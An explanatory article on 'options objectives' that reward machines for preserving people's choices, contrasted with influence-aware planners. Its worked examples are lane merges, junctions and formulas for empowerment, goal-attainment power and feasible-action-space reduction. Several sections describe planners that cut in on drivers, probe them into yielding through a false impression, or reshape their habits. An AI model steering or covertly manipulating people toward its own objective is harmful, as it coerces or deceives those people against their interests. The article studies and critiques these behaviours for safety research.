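# Human empowerment objectives as an alternative to steering modelled humans

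## What does it mean to aim at people's options instead of their choices?

A human empowerment objective rewards a machine that works among people for preserving or increasing a person's options, whichever one the person takes. The name comes from empowerment, a quantity in information theory that measures in bits how much a person's actions could affect later events. Some objectives in this family count options in other ways, and the term "options objective" covers the whole family. Researchers have studied the idea in driving, robot navigation, shared control and language-model assistants. It is an alternative to designing machines that predict how people will respond and then act to get the response that best serves the machine's objective.

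A lane merge shows the difference. A car on a motorway has to move one lane to the left. Another driver is approaching in that lane, slightly behind, and the gap in front of that driver is just long enough for one more vehicle.

Suppose the car runs an influence-aware planner, which is software that predicts how people will respond to the car's actions and chooses actions partly for those responses. It predicts that if the car waits, the driver will hold speed and go past, and the car will lose a few seconds. If the car moves across now, the driver will brake. Moving across scores better, so the car cuts in. The plan relies on the driver braking to avoid a collision.

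In the same car, a planner with an options objective counts the manoeuvres that each path would leave the driver able to make without a collision. Some driving research calls this set the feasible action space. If the car cuts in, the driver can do little except brake. If the car waits and merges behind, the driver can speed up, hold speed or slow down. A path scores higher when it leaves the driver more manoeuvres, regardless of which one the driver picks.

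A usable planner would also have to reward the car's own progress, since a car rewarded only for keeping other people's options open has no reason to merge. So the options-counting car might still pull in ahead of someone when waiting would delay it a lot. It would treat the other driver's braking as a drawback, whereas the influence-aware car pulls in because it expects that driver to brake.

Five terms from control theory and machine learning describe both versions. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, here the positions, headings and speeds of the two cars. An *action* is what someone does in that state, such as steering or accelerating. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every state. The *reward* is a number that scores how well things are going, and the machine picks the actions it calculates will bring the highest total. The *human model* is the machine's representation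 of what a person can do, believes, or is likely to do. The influence-aware planner needs a human model that predicts what the driver will do. The options-counting planner can work with a model of what the driver could do, so the two models can be wrong in different ways.

### Planning through the driver's response

The influence-aware version of the merge comes from *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016). In it, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues objected that autonomous cars usually predicted where other drivers would go and then planned to stay out of their way, which made the cars defensive and hard for others to read. But a car's movements change what other drivers do, and a planner can use that. A poster for the work shows a merge in which a car that treats the human driver as a moving obstacle merges behind them, while a car that plans for the driver's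 reaction merges ahead and counts on them to brake.

The method has two nested steps:

$$u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R} R_R\big(x_0,\, u_R,\, u_H^*(x_0,u_R)\big), \qquad u_H^*(x_0,u_R) = \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x_0,\, u_R,\, u_H)$$

Here $x_0$ is the current state, $u_R$ is the car's sequence of actions over the next short stretch of time, and $u_H$ is the driver's. The right-hand expression is the human model, which assumes that the driver knows the car's plan and responds with the actions that maximize the driver's own reward, $R_H$. The left-hand expression gives the plan that maximizes the car's reward, $R_R$, given that response. The car carries out the first step of the plan, observes the new state, and replans.

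To improve a plan, the software asks how the car's reward changes when the car's actions change a little:

$$\frac{dR_R}{du_R} = \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_R} + \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_H}\,\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R}$$

The standalone term is what the car gains by moving differently while the driver's behaviour stays the same. The product is what the car gains by getting the driver to move differently. It multiplies how much the driver's behaviour affects the car's score by how far the car can shift that behaviour. The product is zero for a planner that treats people as moving obstacles. Steering means acting so that a person makes the particular choice the machine prefers, and it enters the calculation only through the product.

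Sadigh and colleagues estimated the driver's reward by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain recorded behaviour. They recorded one person in a driving simulator and described the driving with a handful of features, including lane position, speed and distance from other cars.

The planner used this to produce manoeuvres nobody had scripted. The car merged in front of a driver to slow them down or to reach its own goal faster. It blocked two lanes so that a driver would move to a third. It backed up slightly at an intersection so that the other driver would go first.

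Ten licensed drivers then took the human part, using a steering wheel and pedals. In some runs the car's reward covered only its own driving. In others it also included a term for a particular human response, such as a penalty that grew with the square of the driver's speed. Drivers went slower or moved left or right when the car planned for them to, and they more often crossed first when it backed up. All these differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001), although people did not follow the predicted paths exactly. A rough model fitted to one person was therefore enough to move ten others in the intended direction. But the study was small and covered only short encounters in a simple simulator, with one human driver at a time, so it is weak evidence about real traffic.

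For the question of manipulation, the runs that penalised the human driver's speed are less interesting, because slowing the driver was part of the objective. When the car only had to reach its own destination, its reward did not include the driver's speed, but it still learned to cut in because that was the quickest way through. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), a journal article from the same group, reported that planning with people's expected responses is more efficient than treating them as moving obstacles, which makes the approach both attractive and worrying.

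Steering can be kind, as when a car reverses to let someone go first, but whether it is kind depends on what the car's reward happens to contain. Sun, Zhan and colleagues, including Anca Dragan from the 2016 team, observed in *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) that cars go from too conservative to too aggressive as optimisation improves. They added a courtesy term that penalises the car for any increase it causes in another driver's cost.

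Researchers are still working on influence-aware planning, and some say openly that they aim to influence people. *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (2025) describes a planner meant to shape human drivers' intentions, demonstrated at a simulated intersection. In *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving*, Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu (2026) want a car to "gently bias human decisions toward cooperative outcomes". Their planner continually estimates whether the other driver is aggressive, neutral or cooperative. It makes small probing movements to refine this estimate and encourage the driver to yield, and it limits the risk of the worst predicted outcomes.

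In 500 simulated lane merges, the planner of Chakravarty and colleagues succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 82% to 92% for three earlier planners. It took 2.03 seconds on average to merge, compared with 4.72 to 6.80 for the others. It also left less space to surrounding vehicles, 7.60 metres compared with 8.10 to 9.84, which the paper presents as a deliberate and safe gain in efficiency. But less space leaves the other drivers fewer options, and none of the paper's measures would count this against the planner. The human drivers in these tests were simulated and reacted predictably to the car's probes, so the results are weak evidence of how real people would respond to being nudged.

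People may well stop responding to steering. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, define influence as a change in human behaviour that helps the robot do its task, and they report that existing methods become less effective with repetition. A driver who has braked several times for an autonomous car's manoeuvre may start accelerating to block it. Their framework lets the robot learn how its current actions change the person's future strategy and plan accordingly. In tests with 11 people alongside a drone and 20 in a driving simulator, it maintained influence better than the methods they compared over more than 25 repeated interactions. But such a planner now targets the driver's habits rather than a single act of braking.

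### Three aims towards a person

In all these designs the car gains by getting a chosen response. Designers can give a machine two other aims towards a person.

One way to help a person is goal inference, which means working out what they want and helping them get it. Suppose the driver in the other lane begins to drift towards an exit. A car using goal inference would estimate that the driver means to leave the motorway, and would keep the way to the exit clear. This helps the driver if the estimate is right, but if it is wrong, the car has cleared a path the driver does not need and may have blocked the one they do.

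A system that aims at people's options tries to keep those options open. A car with this aim keeps both the exit and the lane ahead reachable as far as it can, so it doesn't need to determine whether the driver plans to take the exit. The human model can include less about the driver's wishes, but it still has to represent what the driver is able to do. Someone also has to decide which options count, since many differ only trivially, such as slightly different ways of pressing the brake pedal.

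The same description of a driver can serve more than one of these aims. Oliveira, Nair and Wahlberg (2023), in *Interaction and Decision Making-aware Motion Planning using Branch Model Predictive Control*, model a driver at a merge who may speed up, hold speed or slow down. Their planner gives each of these branches a probability and minimises the car's expected cost across them. For an intersection, they take the probabilities from a model fitted to thirty experienced drivers, and those probabilities shift with the car's own speed and position. The car can therefore lower its expected cost by driving in a way that makes the convenient branch more likely. An options objective would instead reward the car for leaving all three branches feasible.

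Not every restraint on a planner is an options objective. The courtesy term of Sun and colleagues limits how much worse off the car makes the driver, as measured by a cost function, so it needs a good account of what the driver minds. *Interactive Joint Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Chen, Veer and colleagues, 2023) penalises plans that push nearby drivers off the paths a prediction model expects of them, which protects what those drivers were probably going to do anyway. A driver's options also include unlikely actions, like braking late or changing lanes on a whim, and neither restraint gives the car a reason to leave room for those.

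### What counts as manipulation

Steering includes ordinary behaviour that nobody would call manipulation, such as raising a hand at a crossing. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) found no consensus on how to define manipulation, and sorted the existing definitions by four elements: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

Informally, a system has an *incentive* towards a behaviour when that behaviour would increase the reward it receives in training. If we can draw the system's causes and effects as a diagram, we can say more exactly that it has an incentive to control something when a path runs from its actions, through that thing, to its reward. The product in the derivative above describes such a path, which runs through the driver's braking. A system may not act on an incentive, because training may be too short or the system too weak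 to find the behaviour that would increase its reward.

*Intent* separates a systematic pattern from an accident. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system when it can be understood as planning how its behaviour affects some objective, without making any claim about minds. *Covertness* is how unaware the person is of the way the system is trying to change them. *Harm* is the most contested of the four. One proposal compares how the person fares with how they would have fared without the action, but somebody still has to judge which changes are for the worse. Some would also count bypassing a person's judgement as a harm, even when the result is good.

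Together, these give a working definition of manipulation, in which a machine covertly changes a person's beliefs, habits or choices, to the person's harm, as part of a systematic pattern that serves the machine's objective. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), on manipulative tactics in language models, similarly emphasizes covertness and contrasts manipulation with persuasion, which can work through reasons a person is able to examine.

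A *manipulation incentive* is a feature of an objective that rewards changing someone's beliefs, habits or choices by means the person would not endorse. The definition mentions endorsement because not every incentive to change beliefs is manipulative. Carroll and colleagues point out that software that sets the order of maths exercises has an incentive to change what students believe, and would be useless without that incentive.

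By this definition, the merge is a poor example of manipulation. The car has an incentive to make the driver brake, plans for the braking, and leaves the driver worse off, but the driver can see what is happening. Carroll and colleagues would call influence that a person notices and does not agree to coercion, and they cite a definition of coercion as cutting a person's acceptable choices down to one. An options objective penalises that reduction. Manipulation can change what a person believes about their choices while leaving every choice physically available. At the simulated intersection of Chakravarty and colleagues, where neither car has the right of way, the other driver takes the car's small probing movements as a commitment to cross first, and yields. If the car would have stopped, that driver yielded because of a false impression, even though as many manoeuvres were available as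 before.

An options objective doesn't reward any particular choice, so the machine no longer has that reason to make the driver brake. But the reward still depends on the person, through the options they have according to the machine's model of them. Does removing the reward for the choice remove the incentive to manipulate the person, or does it shift that incentive to whatever raises the option count?

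## How can a person's options be measured?

The simplest way to measure a person's options is to count the moves open to them, as a car does when it counts another driver's feasible manoeuvres. This has a precedent in Othello, where *mobility*, the number of moves a player can make, is a good rough guide to who is doing well. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) began from that example in *Empowerment* and saw two problems with counting. First, two actions may have the same result, so a second brake pedal does not give a driver a second option. Second, one action may have different results on different occasions, so a steering wheel that works only some of the time gives less choice than its range of positions suggests.

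Both problems also come up in sending messages, where two signals may sound alike to the receiver and a signal may arrive garbled. So Klyubin and colleagues took their measure from information theory, the mathematics of communication. The measure depends on three quantities: entropy, mutual information and channel capacity. A road junction illustrates all three. A driver there can turn left, turn right, go straight on or turn back, and each move leads to a different place.

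### Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity

*Entropy* measures how uncertain an outcome is. If each outcome $x$ has probability $p(x)$, the entropy is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

and its unit is the bit. An observer who thinks the driver equally likely to end up in any of the four places faces 2 bits of uncertainty, which two yes-or-no questions would settle. If the driver only ever uses two of the roads, and uses them equally often, the entropy is 1 bit. If the driver takes one of them nine times in ten, it drops to 0.47 bits, because the observer can usually guess right. A certain outcome has an entropy of zero.

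High entropy does not mean that the driver is in control. Suppose ice covers the junction and the car slides at random into one of the four roads, whatever the driver does. The entropy of the destination is still 2 bits. *Mutual information* deals with this by measuring how much one thing tells us about another. For an action $A$ and a later state $S$ it is

$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A)$$

where $H(S \mid A)$ is the uncertainty about the destination that remains, on average, once the observer knows what the driver did. On a dry road none remains, so a driver who makes all four moves equally often has a mutual information of 2 − 0 = 2 bits. On ice all of it remains, and the result is 2 − 2 = 0.

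Mutual information depends on the driver's habits as well as on the roads. A driver who always turns left scores 0 even on a dry road, because the destination never varies. *Channel capacity* takes habits out of the calculation. It is the highest mutual information that any way of choosing actions could produce:

$$\max_{p(a)} I(A;S)$$

A communication channel carries signals from a sender to a receiver. Here the driver is the sender, and the destination is the signal that arrives. If a friend can see only where the car ends up, the driver can send the friend any one of four messages, which amounts to 2 bits of information.

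If turning left and going straight on lead to the same place, the friend can tell only three messages apart, and the capacity falls to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. A driver who made the four moves equally often would send only 1.5 bits, because half the trips would end at the shared destination. The driver sends the most information by reaching each destination a third of the time.

### Empowerment

Klyubin and colleagues defined *empowerment* as the capacity of the channel that runs from an agent's actions to what the agent later perceives. An agent here is anything that acts, such as a person, an animal or a robot. For an agent in a known state $s_t$, looking $n$ steps ahead, the formula is

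$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s_t) = \max_{p(a_t,\dots,a_{t+n-1})} I\big(A_t,\dots,A_{t+n-1};\; S_{t+n} \mid s_t\big)$$

The maximum runs over every way of choosing a sequence of $n$ actions. The maximising choice is used only to score the situation, not to predict what the agent will do. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, give the example of a cliff. An agent may score higher at the edge because it could also jump. An agent that seeks high empowerment would not jump, though, because it could do much less at the bottom. If its footing is unreliable, the score is higher a little further back.

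The number of steps, $n$, is the *horizon*. With a horizon of one step, a road into a dead end counts as much as a road into a city. With a longer horizon, the city road counts for more because it leads to more places. With four possible moves at each step, empowerment can be at most $2n$ bits, but many sequences of moves end in the same place. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) point out in *Keep Your Options Open* that in a small, fully predictable grid world, empowerment grows only with the logarithm of $n$. It jumps when the horizon is long enough for the agent to reach something new, such as an object it can move.

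The action sequences are *open-loop*, meaning the agent fixes the whole sequence at the start and cannot react to what happens on the way. Suppose a barrier closes one of two roads at random. A driver who can see the barrier takes the other road, but a driver who has to choose in advance is blocked half the time. Open-loop empowerment can therefore understate the options of anyone who can react to what they observe. Klyubin and colleagues say that a version with feedback is possible but harder to compute.

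The formula still leaves open which options count as different. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of turning a page with the left or right hand. These options are the same if only the visible page matters, but different if the feeling in the hands matters too. They count options as different when the agent's own sensors can tell the results apart. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) keeps the open-loop definition and makes this choice explicit, with a "sensor" that selects which parts of the future state count. If the agent is a person, a designer who picks the sensor is deciding which of that person's abilities are worth protecting.

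### Scoring a robot by someone else's empowerment

Researchers first used empowerment to drive an agent's own behaviour. For example, a controller that seeks high empowerment will keep a bicycle upright without being told to, because it can do little with a bicycle on its side. Salge and Polani proposed that a robot should also compute empowerment for the human beside it. They offered the idea as a replacement for Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, under which robots must protect humans, obey them and preserve themselves.

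Salge and Polani used three channels. *Robot empowerment* runs from the robot's actions to the robot's sensors, and a robot that raises it tends to stay in working order. *Human empowerment* runs from the person's actions to the person's sensors. The robot still chooses only its own actions, but it scores them by their effect on the person's empowerment. *Human-to-robot transfer empowerment* runs from the person's actions to the robot's sensors, so it is high when the person can affect what happens to the robot. Salge and Polani added the third channel because the other two give a robot no reason to stay near anyone.

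Their test scenarios were simulations in a flat space with a few obstacles. For each position the robot could take, they computed one of the three quantities and mapped the results. In one scenario, a laser beam stops the person from moving on but does not hurt the robot. Human empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam and blocks it, which lets the person through. It is low when the robot stands right next to the person, because the robot is in the way. When the robot is far away, its position makes no difference. Blocking the beam raises human empowerment only once the person is close enough to cross it within the horizon.

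In another scenario, the robot shuts down if it comes within a set distance of the person. Transfer empowerment is slightly higher in a ring around the person at that distance, because the person can stop the robot by stepping towards it. The robot's own empowerment drops in the same ring. Salge and Polani conclude that control over a shared part of the world is limited, so what one party gains the other loses. This is one of their reasons for measuring transfer from human to robot rather than from robot to human.

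The person's influence can also pass through the robot's reactions. Salge and Polani simulated a robot that copies the person's movements whenever it can see them. Transfer empowerment was high wherever the robot had a clear view and was outside the shutdown distance. They suggest that people could learn to direct such a robot by gesture. But this measure depends only on how consistently the robot responds, so a robot that reliably moved the opposite way would score just as well.

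Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton had already combined several of these channels in 2016, for a computer-controlled companion in a dungeon game. As Salge and Polani describe it, the companion maximised a weighted sum of its own empowerment, the player's empowerment and a transfer term from companion to player. When two enemies threatened them both, it got itself out of danger first and then killed the enemies. The player had health to spare, so this order may well have suited them. Without the transfer term, the companion would not follow the player down narrow corridors, where it had less room to act. It also kept out of the player's line of fire, because its human model treated every action by the player as equally likely, including shooting the companion. The researchers had to add an assumption that the player meant no harm.

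These results show that the measure can produce sensible preferences when the robot's model is right. They are only weak evidence about real people, since the person in the 2017 maps was a simulated moving point. The robot needs to detect people and have an accurate model of what they can do, what they can perceive and what their actions lead to. Salge and Polani also warn that a short horizon is best suited to detecting short-term obstruction. Environmental laws restrict what people may do now to prevent damage later, and a robot that looks a few steps ahead would register only the restriction.

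### Measuring what the person actually does

Empowerment covers everything the person could do, which makes it hard to compute for someone else. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, point out that the machine needs to know the other agent's possible actions and needs a simulator in which to try them. They wanted measures that a machine could estimate by watching. Their simplest is a count of the states in which the other agent might be after $n$ steps, given the policy it actually follows:

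$$DC^n(s_t) = \big|\{\,s : P(S_{t+n}=s \mid \pi, s_t) > 0\,\}\big|$$

Here $\pi$ is that policy. The count gives a state that the agent almost never reaches the same weight as one it reaches often, so Franzmeyer and colleagues also use the entropy of the future state, $H(S_{t+n} \mid s_t)$. They checked both measures on a small grid with a simulated agent that moved at random. The scores were higher in open areas and lowest in a dead end, as one would hope.

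If actions have predictable results, this entropy equals the mutual information between what the agent does and where it ends up. If they don't, the entropy also includes variation due to chance. On the icy junction, the entropy of the destination is 2 bits although the driver controls nothing. A similar problem arises when the machine moves, because its movements also add to the entropy. Franzmeyer and colleagues remove this contribution by treating the machine's actions as already known when they compute the entropy.

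Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, return to mutual information but compute it for the person's actual behaviour. They call the result *effective empowerment*:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H,\pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, I\big(a^H_t;\, s^+ \mid s_t\big)\Big]$$

In this formula $\pi_H$ and $\pi_R$ are the policies of the human and the robot, and $a^H_t$ is the human's action at time $t$. The state $s^+$ comes a random number of steps later, with near times more likely than distant ones. The discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later decisions. Unlike the formula for ordinary empowerment, this one has no maximum, so a machine can estimate its value from recorded interaction. Myers and colleagues do this by contrastive learning, which trains a model to tell states that followed an action from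 states drawn at random. Some earlier work used a cruder stand-in, the variance of the final states reached by random sequences of actions.

A driver at the junction who uses only two of the roads, and splits 50/50 between them, has 1 bit of effective empowerment for that one decision. A driver who splits 90/10 has 0.47 bits, though the same roads are open to both. Myers and colleagues see an advantage in a measure that depends on behaviour, because the assistant then helps the person reach states they have some use for, not just any state.

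A drawback of effective empowerment is that it gives unused options no value. If the driver always takes the same road, effective empowerment is 0, and a machine could close every other road without lowering it. Yet someone who has never needed the road to the hospital would still object to its closure. The measure can also rise without any new options. If a driver who takes one road 90% of the time and another 10% were led to use both equally, it would rise by 0.53 bits.

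### Measuring which goals are within reach

None of these measures refers to anything the person might want. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows how much that can matter with an example in which a machine can set up a person's controls in one of two ways. In the first, the person can flip any of seven switches, none of which affects anything they could want. In the second, the switches are dead and the person can reach any one of four goals.

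Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compute empowerment over three steps, counting the whole sequence of events and not only the end. With the switches, the person can flip one of seven or none at each step, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. With the goals, the person can reach one of four at one of three times, or reach none, which gives 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. A machine that maximised empowerment would therefore choose the switches, and the person would be unable to reach any goal. Adding switches or steps would widen the gap without limit.

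*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) starts from goals instead. Its measure, *goal-attainment power*, requires a list of goals the person might have, each defined as the set of states that would fulfill it, and a human model that predicts how the person would act if they had a given goal. The machine doesn't have to infer which goal the person really has.

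The calculation begins with the person's capability $C$ for a single goal $g$ from a state $s$:

$$C(s,g) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ fulfils } g\\ 0 & \text{if everything ends at } s \text{ and } g \text{ is unfulfilled}\\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[C(s',g)\big] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The last line averages over the possible next states $s'$ when the person pursues goal $g$ and the machine follows its own policy. The result is the probability that the person reaches the goal, multiplied by a factor $\gamma$ below 1 for each step it takes. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a goal the person is sure to reach in three steps has a capability of 0.73.

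Heitzig and Potham derive much of this from axioms, conditions they think any such measure should meet. Capability should depend only on how likely each course of events is. It should be 0 exactly when the person cannot reach the goal, 1 when the goal is fulfilled and below 1 before then. Its value now should depend only on the probability distribution of its values one step later, and should rise continuously as those values improve. If two situations share a possible next outcome, changing that outcome in the same way in both should not change which situation ranks higher. These conditions leave two increasing functions in the formula unspecified. Heitzig and Potham chose the simplest functions that work, a choice they call pragmatic.

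They then combine the capabilities for all the goals on the list, $\mathcal{G}$, into one number, in bits:

$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} C(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

This $I$ is the person's power and not mutual information, although the symbol is the same. Seven further axioms fix its form up to the value of the exponent $\zeta$. Four of them together force the measure to be a sum over goals inside some increasing function:

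- It makes no difference which goal has which capability.
- Power rises continuously with every capability.
- A goal with equal capability in two situations does not affect which of them ranks higher.
- Adding an unreachable goal to the list changes nothing.

The fifth is that shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. The sixth is that delaying all goals equally should not change how situations rank. Together, these two make each term $C$ raised to an exponent above 1. The last is that the powers of two unconnected situations should add up, which requires a logarithm.

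At the dry junction, with the four destinations as the goals, goal-attainment power is 2 bits, the same as empowerment. The two measures can differ when actions can fail. Suppose the car stalls half the time, whichever road the driver picks. Each of the four goals then has a capability of ½. With $\zeta = 2$, the sum is 4 × (½)² = 1, so the power is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Two roads that always work give a power of log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Empowerment is 1 bit in both cases, because with the stalling car, the driver's choice transmits 2 bits when the car runs and none when it stalls.

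These figures leave out the discount for delay and a condition that Heitzig and Potham call coverage. Coverage requires every state, including the one the person is already in, to fulfil some goal. With it, a person's power can't fall below zero. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues allow both omissions.

The fifth axiom, which scores two dependable roads above four unreliable ones, is a judgement about what matters, and a designer could reasonably reject it. Heitzig and Potham argue that someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has more power than someone who can choose between two coin tosses. But a driver who needs one of the other two roads would rather have the car that stalls.

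The value 2 for $\zeta$ doesn't follow from the axioms either. Heitzig and Potham argue for it from symmetry. A driver who can reach any of $k$ places at will scores log₂ $k$ bits. If the destination is the same whatever the driver does, the score is 0. If the destination is random and chance alone determines it, they think the score should be as far below zero as full control is above it. Only $\zeta = 2$ gives this result. At the icy junction, empowerment is 0 and the entropy of the destination is 2 bits, and the score with $\zeta = 2$ is −2 bits.

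Because the measure includes a model of how people act, it can account for their mistakes. Heitzig and Potham consider a person who picks from a menu and is less likely to find the right item as the menu grows. Their formula has a parameter for how reliably the person chooses. When this parameter and $\zeta$ are both 2, the best menu has about six items, and the person picks the right one about 60% of the time. A menu of 100 items scores about −1 bit, which is worse than having no choice. Empowerment for the same menu would be 6.6 bits.

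Some measures also take false beliefs into account. Suppose someone swaps the signposts at the junction so that every road leads somewhere other than its sign says, and the driver trusts the signs. Empowerment is still 2 bits, because each move still has its own destination. But the driver now reaches none of their goals, so all the capabilities are 0 and goal-attainment power falls without limit. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove more generally that scrambling which goal leads to which outcome doesn't change the information that events carry about which goal a person was pursuing, even if nobody gets what they want any more. A measure that can register deception is attractive if the worry is manipulation, but it registers the swapped signs only if the machine's human model includes the driver's mistaken trust in them.

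The list of goals is another weak point. If a designer lists "home by the coast road" and "home by the main road" separately, getting home counts twice. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the list can distort the result or invite tampering, and they suggest deriving it from the possible states of the world instead. They also combine many people's power into one total, which gives extra weight to those who have the least.

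The choice of measure may matter less in ordinary situations than these examples suggest. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, then ranked each environment's states by empowerment and by a score that rises with goal-attainment power. Roughly four in five pairs of states were in the same order in both rankings. But every outcome in these environments was a possible goal, so there could be no useless switches. Agreement could be much lower in realistic settings.

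### Limits on side effects

Attainable utility preservation and relative reachability also deal with what a machine's actions rule out. Both penalise the machine for departing from a reference course of events, such as what would have happened if it had done nothing. Relative reachability measures which states can still be reached, while attainable utility preservation measures how well the machine could still pursue a range of other objectives. Heitzig and Potham describe their capability measure as a hybrid of the two, but point out that both methods take the machine's perspective and do not measure what people can do.

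Suppose a self-driving car parks across someone's driveway and blocks their car in. The self-driving car can leave at any time, so a side-effect penalty based on the states it can reach or the objectives it can achieve may be close to zero. But the person has lost nearly every trip they could have made. An objective based on the person's options counts that loss. It also gives the machine a reason to clear an obstacle that was already there, whereas a side-effect penalty can at most stop it from adding one.

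The measures of a person's options differ most in what information the machine needs about that person. The last column of the table gives the score at the dry junction for a driver who always takes the same one of the four roads.

| Measure | What the machine has to know about the person | Score for the driver who never varies |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment (Klyubin and colleagues) | Every action the person could take, where each one leads, and which differences the person can perceive | 2 bits |
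| Count of reachable states (Franzmeyer and colleagues) | Which states the person gets to when behaving as usual | 1 state |
| Effective empowerment (Myers and colleagues) | What the person actually does, and what follows from it | 0 bits |
| Goal-attainment power (Heitzig and Potham) | Which goals the person might have, and how they would act on each one, including their mistakes and false beliefs | 2 bits, if the driver would take another road for another goal |

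## How can a car measure the room it leaves other drivers?

The psychologists Gibson and Crooks (1938), in *A theoretical field-analysis of automobile driving*, described a driver's room to move as a *field of safe travel*. They defined it as "the field of possible paths which the car may take unimpeded" (quoted in *Reversible Dynamics, Asymmetric Actions*, a study of parking by Shavit, 2026). Obstacles and the car's limited ability to turn at speed both restrict the field. Gibson and Crooks argued that drivers steer through this field, that it exists "whether or not the driver is aware of it", and that a driver's skill lies in how closely the field they perceive matches the real one.

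They also measured the driver's margin by the *field-zone ratio*, which is the depth of the field divided by the shortest distance in which the car can stop. A driver with 60 metres of clear road and a 30-metre stopping distance has a ratio of 2. Gibson and Crooks thought that drivers keep this ratio constant. Better brakes would therefore not make driving safer, because a driver whose stopping distance fell to 20 metres would soon leave only 40 metres of clear road.

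The idea stayed conceptual for almost 90 years. *The Field of Safe Motion*, a paper by Johnson, Engström and Victor from the robotaxi company Waymo, turns it into a computable test of whether a driver still has a collision-free way out, given what the driver's car can physically do and what other road users might foreseeably do. The test helps to assess someone's driving, but a driver can have a way out and still have lost most of their choices. A planner meant to leave people room therefore has to calculate how many of their options its next action would remove.

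### Counting the actions that remain

George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023) built such a measure in *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility*, though their aim was to work out how far one road user is causally responsible for what happens to another. Feasible Action-Space Reduction, or FeAR, is the fraction of someone's feasible actions that another road user's action removes. Suppose a blue car pushes into a junction, a yellow car slows down for it, and a red car behind has to slow down too. The blue car has removed some of the yellow car's feasible actions, even though nobody has collided.

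The 2023 version uses a grid. Each road user can stay put or move up to four squares in one of four directions, which makes 17 possible moves. A move is feasible if it causes no collision. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, extended the measure to continuous motion. There an action is an acceleration, with a size and a direction, that stays constant for a short window of time. For a car and a nearby driver, the calculation goes like this:

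1. Divide the driver's possible accelerations into cells, each covering a small range of sizes and a small range of directions.
2. For each cell, simulate the paths that the accelerations at its four corners would produce. Check the area these paths span, one short interval at a time, against fixed obstacles and the paths of other road users. Discard the cell if anything overlaps.
3. Add up the areas of the cells that remain. All cells are the same size, so this amounts to counting them.
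4. Replace the car's action with its baseline action, leave everyone else's actions as they are, and count again.

The *baseline action*, which George and colleagues call the *move de rigueur*, is what people would normally expect the car to do in a given situation. It could be as simple as holding speed and direction, or come from a model of how pedestrians make way for each other.

If $i$ is the car and $j$ is the driver, the score is

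$$\text{FeAR}_{i,j} = Z\!\left(\frac{V_j(\mu_i) - V_j(a_i)}{V_j(\mu_i) + \epsilon}\right)$$

Here $V_j(\mu_i)$ is the driver's feasible total when the car takes its baseline action $\mu_i$, and $V_j(a_i)$ is the total when the car takes its actual action $a_i$. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero, and $Z$ limits the score to the range from −1 to 1. The score is positive when the car leaves the driver fewer feasible actions than the baseline would, which George and colleagues call *assertive*, and negative when it leaves more, which they call *courteous*. It is 0 when the car takes its baseline action and 1 when the car leaves the driver no feasible action.

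### What the case studies found

The 2025 article starts with a robot that makes a U-turn across a pedestrian's path while the pedestrian slows down. Against a baseline of constant speed and direction, the robot scores 0.3 towards the pedestrian, because it removes 30% of the pedestrian's feasible accelerations. The pedestrian scores −0.1 towards the robot, because slowing down gives the robot a little more room.

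In other cases, the measure departs from everyday judgement. When two road users are on crossing paths, slowing down can score as assertive (0.1) and speeding up as courteous (−0.2), because speeding up clears the other's way sooner. Two road users who accelerate past each other in opposite directions score 0.2 and 0.1, although their paths never cross. Time to collision, a common safety measure, is undefined in that case.

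Scores also rise in tight spaces. The affected person has fewer feasible actions in a corridor, so losing the same number takes away a larger share. Losing three cells removes a quarter of them if there were twelve, but half if there were six. The measure therefore protects people most when they already have little room, which seems right for something meant to protect options.

The score fails when two road users hem someone in together. George and colleagues place a stationary agent between two others that both accelerate towards it. The stationary agent has no feasible action left, but both of the others score 0, because if either one had followed its baseline, the other would still have caused a collision. Two cars that each tried to minimise this score could box a driver in without either having a reason to back off.

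These scenes are all simulated, and George and colleagues chose most of them to show how the metric behaves. The researchers checked the formula against their own intuitions about who is being pushy, but didn't compare its scores with how much room real drivers feel they have.

### How much the baseline decides

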